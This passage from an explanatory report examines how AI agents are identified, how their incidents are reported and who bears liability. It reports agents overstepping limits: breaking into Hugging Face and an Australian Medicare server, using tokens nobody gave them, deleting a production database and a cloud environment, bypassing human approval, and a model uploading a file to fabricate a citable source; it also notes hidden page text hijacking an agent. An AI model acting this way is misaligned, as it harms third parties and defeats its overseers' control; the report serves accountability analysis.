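2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software signs parts of the request with the private key and adds the address of the operator's website.
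3. The site that receives the request fetches the public key, checks the signature and checks that it has not expired.

In simplified form, a signed request to the retailer's shop might look like this:

```
GET /lamps
Host:             shop.example
Signature-Agent:  agents.example
Signature-Input:  covers=(host, signature-agent)
                  created=10:04:12  expires=10:05:12
                  key=poqk  tag=web-bot-auth
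Signature:        jdq0SqOw...
```

Unlike a user-agent string, the signature cannot be forged without the private key. But the signature here covers only the two sites' names, so it would not prove which page the agent requested or what it typed into a form. A shop that wants evidence for later disputes should ask for signatures that also cover the page address and form contents, and should save them with the request.

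A vendor may use one key for all its customers, in which case the signature identifies only the vendor. An agent identifier, a number for one agent or one session, can then help trace the user. The site records the number without needing to know who the user is, and the vendor can look it up after a complaint. If an agent used the same number everywhere, sites could combine their records and follow its user around the web. A different number for each site would prevent most of this, and the vendor could still trace each one.

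For payments, the shop and the bank also want evidence that the customer agreed to pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, uses signed statements called mandates to record what the customer authorised. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced a month later, builds on signed web requests. Visa approves agents for its programme, and an approved agent's signature shows the shop whether the agent is there to browse or to pay.

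Google announced AP2 with more than 60 partner organisations, but a bank can support a protocol without having processed any purchases through it. The share of agents' requests or purchases that carry a valid signature would be a much better measure of adoption than the number of partners.

### One purchase and its signatures

Suppose a customer, Okafor, tells her shopping agent to buy a lamp for up to £50. A £400 sofa arrives instead, and she disputes the charge. If the shop, the agent's vendor and her bank had used all these methods, the records could include the following. The mandates are those in the first version of AP2.

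| Record | Who signs it | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web request | The agent's vendor | The vendor's key signed a request to this shop | Which customer sent the agent, and why |
| Visa signature | The agent or its vendor | An agent in Visa's programme came to pay | Whether it chose the right item |
| Intent mandate | Okafor's device | She set these limits beforehand | Whether the agent kept to them |
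| Shop's signature on the cart | The retailer | It offered this sofa at £400 | Whether anyone wanted it |
| Okafor's signature on the cart | Her device | Somebody who could unlock the device approved this cart | Whether she read it |
| Payment mandate | Okafor's device | The bank received notice that an agent took part | Whether the goods were right |

If Okafor was present at the purchase and signed the cart, the retailer has good evidence against her. If the agent bought the sofa while she was asleep, she didn't sign the cart, so the investigators compare it with her intent mandate. The mandate allows a lamp for up to £50 and the cart contains a sofa for £400, so the agent exceeded its authority. A program could have detected this and blocked the payment.

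The comparison gives no clear answer if the mandate reads "something to brighten up the living room, up to £500". Every signature would be valid, but Okafor and the retailer could still disagree about whether she had ordered a sofa. Like the tokens inside the retailer's own systems, the signatures can preserve an instruction exactly but can't make it more precise.

### Agents that do not identify themselves

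All these methods work only if the operator wants others to recognise its agent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials and are unlikely to have signed their requests. A site also cannot treat a missing signature as a warning, because people's browsers do not sign their requests either. It could refuse unsigned requests from software, but it would first have to tell software from people, which is the problem signatures were meant to solve.

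A valid signature does not guarantee that an agent will behave well. If hidden text on a web page takes control of Okafor's agent, the vendor's software will keep signing the agent's requests. The victim could still use the signature to see immediately whom to call.

The operator's own records are the best source for identifying an unsigned agent. The operator can log the destination of every request a research agent sends out of the company's network, then search that log whenever another organisation reports an intrusion by an unknown agent. If OpenAI had been able to run such a search when Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion on 16 July, it might have recognised its own agents that day instead of on 20 July. The search would be less complete if the agents had relayed their traffic through other companies' machines, because the log might record only the first of those machines.

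### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

The most prominent dispute over identification concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in agent, the Assistant, can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that Amazon sued in November 2025, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person and for refusing to stop. Amazon also said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

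Amazon argues that a shop should know when software is using a customer's account, both for security and so that it can refuse access. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to keep customers in front of its advertisements, because agents "don't have eyeballs" (The Indian Express, *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*). Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon was also trying to protect its own AI tools from competition (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

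Perplexity had a practical reason not to identify its Assistant to Amazon, because Amazon would have blocked it. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, and Perplexity then declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

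A federal judge in California ordered Perplexity off Amazon's site on 9 March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit appeals court suspended the order a week later and overturned it on 4 August. The appeals court based its decision on how Perplexity's Assistant works, which the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the federal law against hacking or its Californian equivalent.

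This design also limits what Amazon could learn from its logs. The agent's requests come from the customer's own computer and account, and Amazon says they look like ordinary Chrome traffic. If the agent ordered the wrong item, the logs would identify only the customer.

The ruling does not give agents a general right to conceal what they are. The court left open claims based on contract, including Amazon's terms of service. Cooley notes that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Many agents run on their makers' servers and would therefore be at greater legal risk.

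Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court refused Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Perplexity can therefore keep shopping on Amazon for now, but Amazon could still turn to the Supreme Court, and its lawsuit continues in the lower court without a final judgment.

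The case for identifying agents is strong for incident response, because a shop that cannot distinguish a customer from her agent will suspect the customer of whatever the agent does. But Perplexity's objection is also sound as long as a shop can use that identification to exclude competitors. A law could address both concerns by requiring agents to identify themselves when they log in or pay, and by limiting the reasons for which a large shop may turn them away. Requiring identification for every page view would be harder to justify, since a wrong page view rarely hurts anybody and the requirement would expose much more of what people read.

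### Who must report an incident, and how soon

Once an operator knows that its agent has harmed someone, the law may require a report. The main rules differ in what they cover and when the clock starts. This was their status in early December 2026:

| Rule | Who reports what | To whom | Deadline and start of the clock | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories with the most capable models: serious incidents | EU AI Office and national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm, from awareness of the model's involvement | Applies since August 2025 to companies that signed |
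| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems: serious incidents | Authority in the country where the incident happened | Usually 15 days from awareness, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread harm | Original date 2 August 2026, but see below |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models: critical safety incidents | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since 1 January 2026 |
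| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models: safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Organisations in charge of personal data: breaches that put people at risk | Data protection authority, and those affected if the risk is high | 72 hours from awareness for the authority, "without undue delay" for people | In force |
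| Australia's data breach scheme | Organisations holding personal information: breaches likely to cause serious harm | Privacy regulator and those affected | As soon as practicable once there are reasonable grounds to believe it happened, with up to 30 days to assess a suspicion | In force |

Article 73 depends on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the European Commission has proposed to postpone. If those rules do not yet apply, Article 73 has little effect, even after its own start date.

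OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment (behaviour that departs from what a model's developer or user intended). The Next Web responded that OpenAI has signed the EU code in full, but acknowledged that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts fits none of the code's categories cleanly. The Californian law is similarly narrow. Apart from incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, it mainly covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

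Reports under the AI rules in the table go to public authorities, and none of the rules sets a deadline for telling the organisation whose system an agent entered. Data breach law covers notifying the people affected, but it places the duty on whoever was responsible for the data, which after an intrusion is usually the organisation whose system was entered. If an agent caused a leak at a retailer's supplier, the retailer could hear promptly from the supplier, because data protection law and most contracts require it, but hear nothing from the agent's operator.

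The reporting deadlines also start only when the operator learns of an incident or makes a determination about it, so a company that never reviews its agents' transcripts may never have to report. Counting from the event would be unworkable because operators can't report what they don't know. The rules therefore need a separate duty to look for incidents. Without one, an operator that searches its records thoroughly, as OpenAI did after July, takes on obligations that a careless competitor avoids.

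### The Medicare breach under these rules

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, Australian time. Each deadline in the table runs from 12 August, the latest date OpenAI could have learned of the breach.

| Rule | Deadline | Would it have applied? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August | Doubtful: the model was for internal use, and the server was Australian |
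| AI Act, Article 73 | 27 August | No: a research agent of this kind is not a high-risk system on the EU market |
| SB 53 | 27 August | Probably not: no known injury, catastrophic harm or deception of OpenAI |
| RAISE Act | 15 August | No: not yet in force |
| GDPR | 15 August | No: no evidence of access to personal data |
| Australia's data breach scheme | No fixed date | No: no evidence of access to personal information |

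The email arrived 24 days after the shortest EU deadline that might have applied, but that deadline was for reporting to Brussels. No rule in the table clearly required OpenAI to notify Australia by any date. Australian officials seem to have reached a similar view at first. Information Age reports that a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September stated that the breach had no regulatory implications.

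The intrusion may still have been unlawful, even though no reporting deadline applied. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the government sought urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and set up a taskforce whose findings will also inform new AI legislation. The case shows that this legislation would have to add a duty on the operator to notify the affected organisation directly, whether or not the agent reached personal data.

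### OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment

On 16 September 2026, six days after the Medicare email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, its rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with six reports on individual cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and less frequent than ideal.

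Any employee can now flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate, decide whether the public should hear of it and place it on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

| Track | Kind of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Needs little further investigation | Within 6 business days |
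| Minor investigation | Needs more technical review | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, or "slow track" | Complex, and may require notice to outsiders or a wider safety review | No fixed date |

A published report covers what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. This is an improvement for researchers, who previously often had to wait for OpenAI to collect several cases or release a new model.

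The objection is that the cases with victims may take longest. One of the first six reports concerned a model that found the answer to a question about lake sizes, then uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite a source. A case like that now has a target of 6 or 12 business days, while a break-in at a government portal has no target. Tom's Hardware confirms that cases affecting a third party go on the slow track. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI says that the Hugging Face attack would have belonged there too.

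There is a good reason not to set a short public deadline for such cases: other attackers could learn where to look from a report published before the victim has repaired its server. The victim may also want a say in the timing. On 18 September, the head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything about the breach without mutual agreement. OpenAI, however, intends to publish an initial notice on slow-track cases as soon as possible, and after the Hugging Face attack it went public a day after the two companies had made the connection.

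But this argument applies to public disclosure, and a private message to the victim carries much less risk. The framework would be stronger with a second deadline for that message, counted from when OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think that an agent entered somebody else's system. The framework also leaves the decision to publish with the company whose reputation is at stake. OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents only after outsiders reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, which hosts software packages, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

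### Early partial notice or later complete notice

An operator that discovers a possible intrusion can warn the victim immediately with little information, or investigate first and send a full account. An early warning may be wrong. In August, OpenAI was searching billions of agent runs. If it had emailed every organisation that a monitor flagged, many would have spent days looking for intrusions that never happened, and after enough false warnings they would probably have stopped reading the emails.

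OpenAI said it did not tell the public about the wiki because it did not regard the episode as a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour. It also said it had often waited until it could report several instances together. These reasons make some sense for research findings, since readers learn more from ten related cases than from one. They would not justify a delay in telling Services Australia, which could do nothing about the open flaw in its server until somebody reported it.

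OpenAI's eventual email was brief. It said a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, had read parts of program files and settings, and had created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. If its security team already knew most of this on 12 August, as its internal record suggests, the team could have sent a similar message that week.

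The choice of channel caused further delay. Under its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, OpenAI generally reports software flaws through the channel the recipient has set up for such reports. The Medicare email followed that custom, describing a "security vulnerability" to the agency's public inbox, which the minister responsible later said also received hoaxes. The custom suits a researcher who has found a flaw and done no damage. When an operator's own agent has already used the flaw, the recipient also has to search its logs for what the agent did. The operator should therefore tell the recipient about the agent's actions at the start of the report, preferably by telephone. The policy lets OpenAI use another channel at its discretion.

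On 29 September OpenAI apologised to Australians for the breach and its handling of it, and promised to improve (Xinhua, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*, 2026). It also agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in Sydney (SBS News, *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites*, 2026). Prime Minister Albanese had already said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that the company's protocols were not good enough. These admissions make it difficult to defend the 29 days as careful investigation.

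Cybersecurity and data protection laws largely resolve the choice between speed and completeness by providing for a quick first report, with details to follow. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers important services such as energy and hospitals, requires an early warning within 24 hours of awareness of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month after that. The GDPR lets an organisation supply details in phases, and Article 73 of the EU AI Act allows an incomplete first report. Even without a legal requirement, an agent's operator can tell a victim what it knows at first and add details later.

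Suppose the retailer's complaints agent finds a courier's access key in an old email and uses it to look up parcels. Within an hour or two of discovering this, the retailer could telephone the courier and send the following:

```
An AI agent we operate entered your parcel system today
between 11:02 and 11:40 UTC with a key we had not given it.
```

Source address:  203.0.113.24
Key used:        ends in 7c1e
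Known so far:    it read at least 14 parcel records
Not yet known:   whether it read others or changed anything
Our action:      we stopped the agent at 12:15 UTC
Please now:      cancel the key and save today's logs
Next update:     18:00 UTC, even if we have nothing new
```

The retailer should include the name and number of someone who can answer questions that evening. The retailer can send the warning, and the courier can cancel the key, before either knows why the agent used it. If the warning is mistaken, the courier has replaced one key unnecessarily. For most systems, a mistake like this does little harm, but an operator should check more carefully before asking a hospital to take something offline.

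## Deciding who is responsible

After an incident is reported, the parties still have to decide who pays for it. The courier may want compensation from the retailer, and the retailer may want to recover the money from the agent's vendor. The retailer's managers also have to decide whether an employee did anything wrong. These questions can have different answers, because a company may owe compensation for a mistake that only its supplier can correct.

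### What each party controlled

A practical first step is to ask what each party could have done differently. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does this in detail by listing what each kind of actor controls. IMDA convened more than 20 people for the paper from government, universities, law firms and companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The table applies the paper's list to the wrong refund for the main kinds of actor, and adds a separate row for an approver.

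| Party | What it controlled | Possible failing |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests and built-in limits | The model guesses when it should ask |
| Tool maker | What the payment tool accepts | The tool takes any order number |
| Agent's vendor | The harness, system prompt and approval features | Nothing compares the refund with the complaint |
| Retailer | The agent's tasks, permissions and monitoring | It allows refunds of up to £500 without approval |
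| Malik, who gave the instruction | The wording, and any check of the results | "Clear the overdue complaints" is too vague |
| Approver, if there was one | One decision, based on what the screen showed | She approves the refund without opening the email |

The retailer knows its refunds but cannot retrain the model to change how the agent tends to behave. The model developer can, but it knows little about those refunds. Harm therefore often requires several parties to fail.

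An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows how several parties' choices can combine to cause harm. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 met a credential problem in a test environment in April 2026. On its own initiative, the agent tried to fix the problem with a cloud access token it had found in an unrelated file, and it deleted the storage holding the company's production database. PocketOS could have kept the token elsewhere, the token could have carried narrower permissions, and Cursor or Anthropic could have made the agent less willing to use a token that nobody had given it.

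### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage in part of mainland China interrupted AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that the outage lasted 13 hours and followed changes that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make. According to Reuters' summary of the report, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention" and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

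Amazon answered in a public statement that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It argued that a misconfigured role (a set of permissions) could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It said it had since added numerous safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access. The Decoder reports that the company also called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence".

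These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon did not deny that the agent deleted the environment, and the newspaper also covered the permissions. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a repost of the newspaper's story, quotes Amazon as saying that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before taking any action, but that this engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Employees told the newspaper that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the operator's permissions. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but in this case they did not.

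The misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent chose it. If either had been different, the outage would probably not have happened, so both sides could be partly right. Calling the agent's involvement a coincidence is a stronger claim, because it implies that an engineer with the same permissions might just as easily have done the same. These records could test it:

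| Evidence | Would support the newspaper's emphasis | Would support Amazon's |
|---|---|---|
| The engineer's request | It asked for a small repair | It asked for a complete rebuild |
| Approval prompts | The agent never presented the deletion for approval | The engineer approved it or had turned the prompts off |
| History of the role | AWS routinely gave agents such broad access | Somebody had given this role extra rights by mistake |
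| Rules for manual changes | A person would have needed a colleague's approval | A person could have made the change alone |
| Repeated runs in a test copy | Kiro often deletes where engineers would repair | Engineers also choose to rebuild |

AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it, according to TechRadar, so outsiders cannot make these comparisons. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but even if that is true, an average error rate does not show what caused this outage.

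"User error" is also too vague to identify who within Amazon was responsible. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured the role, and giving agents their operators' full permissions is a management decision. Peer review addresses part of the problem, but Amazon's wording doesn't specify whether a colleague reviews each change or only the grant of access. A colleague who reviewed only the access would have had no chance to question the deletion.

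The dispute matters little to AWS's customers, because Amazon made the agent, employed the engineer and ran the service. In the retailer's case, these roles belong to different companies, so a finding of "user error" could leave the retailer with a loss that its vendor helped to cause.

### Why the agent cannot take the blame

The best-known decision on this point is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. This contradicted another page on the airline's website, and Air Canada refused the refund.

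The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* says Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. In the decision, that wording is the tribunal's summary of a position the airline had not explained. The tribunal called it "a remarkable submission" and held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether from a fixed page or a chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

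Moffatt v. Air Canada is weaker support for claims about agents than its fame suggests, because it came from a small claims tribunal and the chatbot only gave information. The tribunal also held Air Canada liable only after finding that the airline had failed to take reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt, the passenger, had reasonably relied on the answer.

In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled on Perplexity's shopping assistant in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, and called the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the federal hacking law. Perplexity had argued that any intent behind the assistant's actions belonged to the user. Amazon had argued that the actions should count as Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers directed the assistant. In the Kiro case, where Amazon had made the agent, it blamed the user. Amazon's positions are not strictly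 contradictory, since the lawsuit concerned access to computers and the outage concerned permissions, but they show how a company's view of responsibility can depend on whether it made the agent.

The court decided only who had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, and acknowledged "little to no existing caselaw" on assigning responsibility for such agents. The ruling may also do little to help OpenAI, which a nonprofit has sued under California's computer access law over its agents' intrusions, because no outside customer was directing the agent in those incidents, whereas one was directing Perplexity's assistant. But according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's overview, hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing.

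Lawyers also draw on the law of agency, which governs when one person's acts bind another. American legal doctrine treats a program as its user's instrument and not as an "agent" in this sense, according to Dickinson Wright. Mondaq's *Agentic AI Part II* nevertheless expects courts to ask similar questions about the company behind the program:

- **Actual authority.** Did the company permit the action, through an instruction, a setting or repeated practice? The retailer's £500 limit would be evidence that it permitted refunds of that size.
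- **Apparent authority.** Did the company lead outsiders to believe that the agent could act for it? A customer who receives a refund and an apology from the retailer's own address has good reason to think so.
- **Ratification.** Did the company knowingly accept the benefits afterwards? If an agent orders cheap lamps without permission and the retailer knowingly sells them, it may have to honour the order.

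The vendor may still be liable. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that a company selling AI software for screening job applicants could be liable as the employers' agent. The decision did not establish that Workday was liable.

### Negligence when nobody expected the harm

A victim without a contract usually has to show that somebody was careless. The Singapore group tested this with an invented case. Alice tells a personal assistant agent to book a popular class that opens at midnight. She has instructed it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. The document with her card details is unavailable during maintenance by its cloud provider, so the agent breaks into the provider's servers. The intrusion prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' data, and some of them lose money to identity theft. The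 agent's written reasoning shows that it considered asking Alice but went ahead because she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The provider and its customers would have to establish four things to win a negligence claim:

1. **A duty of care.** The harm must be foreseeable and the parties closely enough connected. The group doubted that the agent's vendor owed a duty to every stranger its agent might affect.
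2. **A breach.** The defendant must have taken less than reasonable care. Alice had set a sensible restriction, and the vendor may have tested the agent properly.
3. **Causation.** The breach must have caused the loss. The agent's reasoning suggests that a better instruction from Alice would not have helped, but such reasoning does not reliably match what influenced a model.
4. **Foreseeable damage.** The type of harm must have been reasonably foreseeable, although the exact way it happened need not have been.

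The last distinction favours victims. A company that runs a trading agent can foresee financial losses, so it may be liable even if the agent causes them in a way nobody expected, such as stealing from other people's accounts. In Alice's case, some members thought that breaking into a server was too far removed from booking a class. Others replied that everyone involved knew agents could behave unexpectedly and had accepted that risk.

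Developers can probably claim surprise less easily now than when the group published its paper in May 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have since all acknowledged that their models breached other companies' systems. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that more such incidents could make it easier to argue that a breach was foreseeable. A breach that the developer could foresee can still be unforeseeable for the user. Alice could reasonably say that she had no idea her booking assistant might hack a server.

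The Singapore group accepted that negligence may still leave victims without compensation if everyone took reasonable care. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the same problem and questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability when care cannot eliminate the risk. The main alternative is strict liability, under which the victim need not prove fault. Several companies in the chain could be liable together, with one paying the victim first and then recovering shares from the others.

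The group disagreed about this. Supporters wanted to spare victims a technical dispute about training, software and instructions. Opponents warned of unlimited claims and said careful companies would be treated like careless ones. A cap on damages or a restriction to high-risk uses would partly address the first objection. The second objection is less persuasive, because careful companies should have fewer incidents to pay for and could recover more from careless partners.

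Product liability already works without proof of fault in many places, but the victim must show that a product was defective. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI systems placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a defendant disobeys a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. Individuals can claim under the directive for injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but companies cannot claim for purely financial losses, so the retailer could not use it to recover the £400.

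### Contracts that pass the loss along

Between companies, the contract often matters more than any of these theories. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider whose updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If every supplier in the chain includes such a clause, the loss falls on the party with the least bargaining power, often a consumer or small company. Some countries, including Singapore, limit these clauses by law.

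The clauses normally bind only those who agreed to them. Alice's vendor can tell her that she is responsible for whatever its agent does, but the cloud provider can still sue the vendor, though it would have to prove its case.

A buyer has the most influence before signing a contract. The retailer could ask the vendor to keep traces for six months, hand them over within a day of an incident, and pay for losses when the agent ignores a recorded restriction. The promise to pay would be hard to enforce without the other two, because the retailer would need the trace to prove that the restriction existed and that the agent ignored it.

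### When the log cannot separate the instruction from the choice

Suppose someone using Malik's login cancels a delivery booking with a small haulage firm, which loses £6,000 because it had turned away other work. Malik had told her agent to "sort out the late deliveries" and says she did not want a cancellation. The agent's vendor suggests she cancelled the booking herself or later gave the agent a clearer instruction. The agent's trace is gone, and the only remaining log line is `cancel booking=5512 user=j.malik`.

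One view is that the retailer should be responsible because it granted the authority. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors, and argues that responsibility lies with those who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence. This works well for the haulier, which can claim its £6,000 without proving whether Malik or the agent cancelled the booking, because the retailer is responsible for both its employee and its tool.

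The argument is less convincing when an agent takes authority that nobody gave it, as with the token at PocketOS. Leaving the token accessible to the agent may have been careless, but it did not authorise the agent to use it. Making deployers pay for everything would also give developers little financial reason to correct behaviour that only they can change.

A second proposal would make developers share the cost of behaviour that users could not foresee. In the haulier's case, the retailer cannot show that the agent chose the cancellation, so the vendor would pay nothing, even if its agent was at fault. Even with a full trace, a contract that capped the vendor's liability at one year's fees (£2,400) could leave the retailer with at least £3,600 of the loss.

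Courts could reduce this problem by holding missing records against whoever should have kept them. The Air Canada tribunal did something similar on a narrower point. It accepted Moffatt's figure for the bereavement fare because the airline knew what the fare would have been but provided no evidence. If the vendor's harness never saved Malik's messages, a court could presume that she had not ordered the cancellation. If the retailer had chosen to delete its traces after a week, the presumption should go against the retailer. Companies afraid of this rule might keep customers' emails for years, but a fixed retention period would limit that.

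Missing records could also affect whether the law treats an AI system's conduct as intentional, under a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay that Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarises. One of the proposal's five factors is whether anyone, including the system's makers, can explain or reconstruct the system's behaviour.

A third approach gives every agent a named owner, as Reid and colleagues recommend. The owner can stop the agent, explain its permissions and find out why nobody kept the trace, even though she cannot tell from the haulier's log who cancelled the booking. These duties do not depend on knowing who was at fault. If "owner" instead means the person who takes the blame, the company has only replaced Malik's name with another. It is fair to hold an owner responsible for an agent's permissions and records if she can change them, but not for a flaw in a model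 she could not inspect.

The most workable arrangement is for the retailer to pay the haulier first and then claim a share from the vendor. Missing records would count against whoever should have kept them, and the named owner would make sure that the records exist. Some disputes between the retailer and the vendor would remain unresolved, but the haulier would not have to wait for them to be settled.

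### What an approval click can show

If Malik had clicked "approve" before the cancellation, her click would be good evidence that she had a chance to stop it, but not necessarily that she understood the request. Her understanding would depend on what the screen showed and how many other requests she had already handled.

Suppose an agent asks for approval 80 times a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Checking every request would take 40 minutes, while clicking "approve" after three seconds each time would take four minutes. Most people will start clicking quickly, especially if the first 70 requests were harmless. If only four of the 80 actions are hard to reverse, the company could require approval for just those, and careful checks would take two minutes a day.

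The Singapore group accepted that meaningful human review becomes harder as agents get faster and more complex. It suggested monitoring routine work and reserving human authorisation for significant decisions. Its working list also includes failing to review an action at a required point as a possible user error. That is fair if the user had the time and information to review the action. If the company designed a process that prompts the user 80 times a day, it shares responsibility for careless approvals.

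To judge a click, investigators need more than its time. A useful record might look like this:

```
Request shown:    Cancel delivery booking 5512
Consequence:      GBP6,000 job, cannot be restored
Shown at:         14:06:10
Approved at:      14:06:11 by j.malik
Earlier requests: 63 today, all approved
```

Malik's approval of the cancellation after one second, following 63 other approvals, is weak evidence that she considered the consequence. It does not prove she was careless either, because she might have discussed the cancellation with a colleague just before. The company can test its approval process by occasionally inserting a harmless but obviously wrong request, such as a refund for an order that does not exist. If staff approve nine out of ten of these, their other approvals are weak evidence that they checked the requests.

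An approval rule also needs software to enforce it. At Meta, an agent posted its answer without the engineer's approval. The Singapore paper describes an agent that had fixed a bug and needed the head of engineering to authorise the change. He was off work in another time zone, and the agent found a way to deploy it without him. An approval requirement that an agent can bypass should not count as evidence that a person approved the result.

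### What the cyber agencies ask of organisations

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, turns several of these points into practical advice. The May guidance warns that when several agents plan, retrieve information and act together, it can be hard to tell which component or design choice caused an error. It asks organisations to:

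- define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies, and clearly assign responsibility for errors
- let system designers or operators, and never the agent, decide when a person must approve an action
- require human approval before high-impact actions, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it
- give each agent its own identity, list it in a register and regularly compare the register with the agents actually running
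- record who delegated authority to whom and when that authority expires
- log agents' actions and exchanges by default, in places where the agents cannot change the records.

One of its invented examples shows why permission alone is a poor guide to blame. An insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider is not in the privileged IT group. The insider is responsible for the request, but the organisation gave the agent access that let an unauthorised employee destroy evidence.

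The guidance recommends investigating incidents with Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method for finding causes across a whole system. In the Kiro case, a CAST investigation would cover the permission policy and the missing second approval as well as the engineer's decisions and the agent's behaviour.

The agencies let each organisation decide who is responsible for what, and their advice is not binding. They also say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An agent that pays refunds of up to £500 or changes production systems may already be outside that limit. A company that exceeds it should record who accepted the risk.

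For the complaints agent, the retailer could meet much of the advice on accountability with a short entry in its register:

```
Agent:            complaints-agent
Owner:            Head of Customer Service
Risk accepted by: Finance Director, until 31 March
May halt it:      owner, any duty manager, security team
Approval needed:  refunds above GBP250, all cancellations
Set by:           Finance Director; the agent cannot change it
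Records kept:     full traces 6 months, by the vendor
Pays outsiders:   the retailer, then claims from the vendor
```

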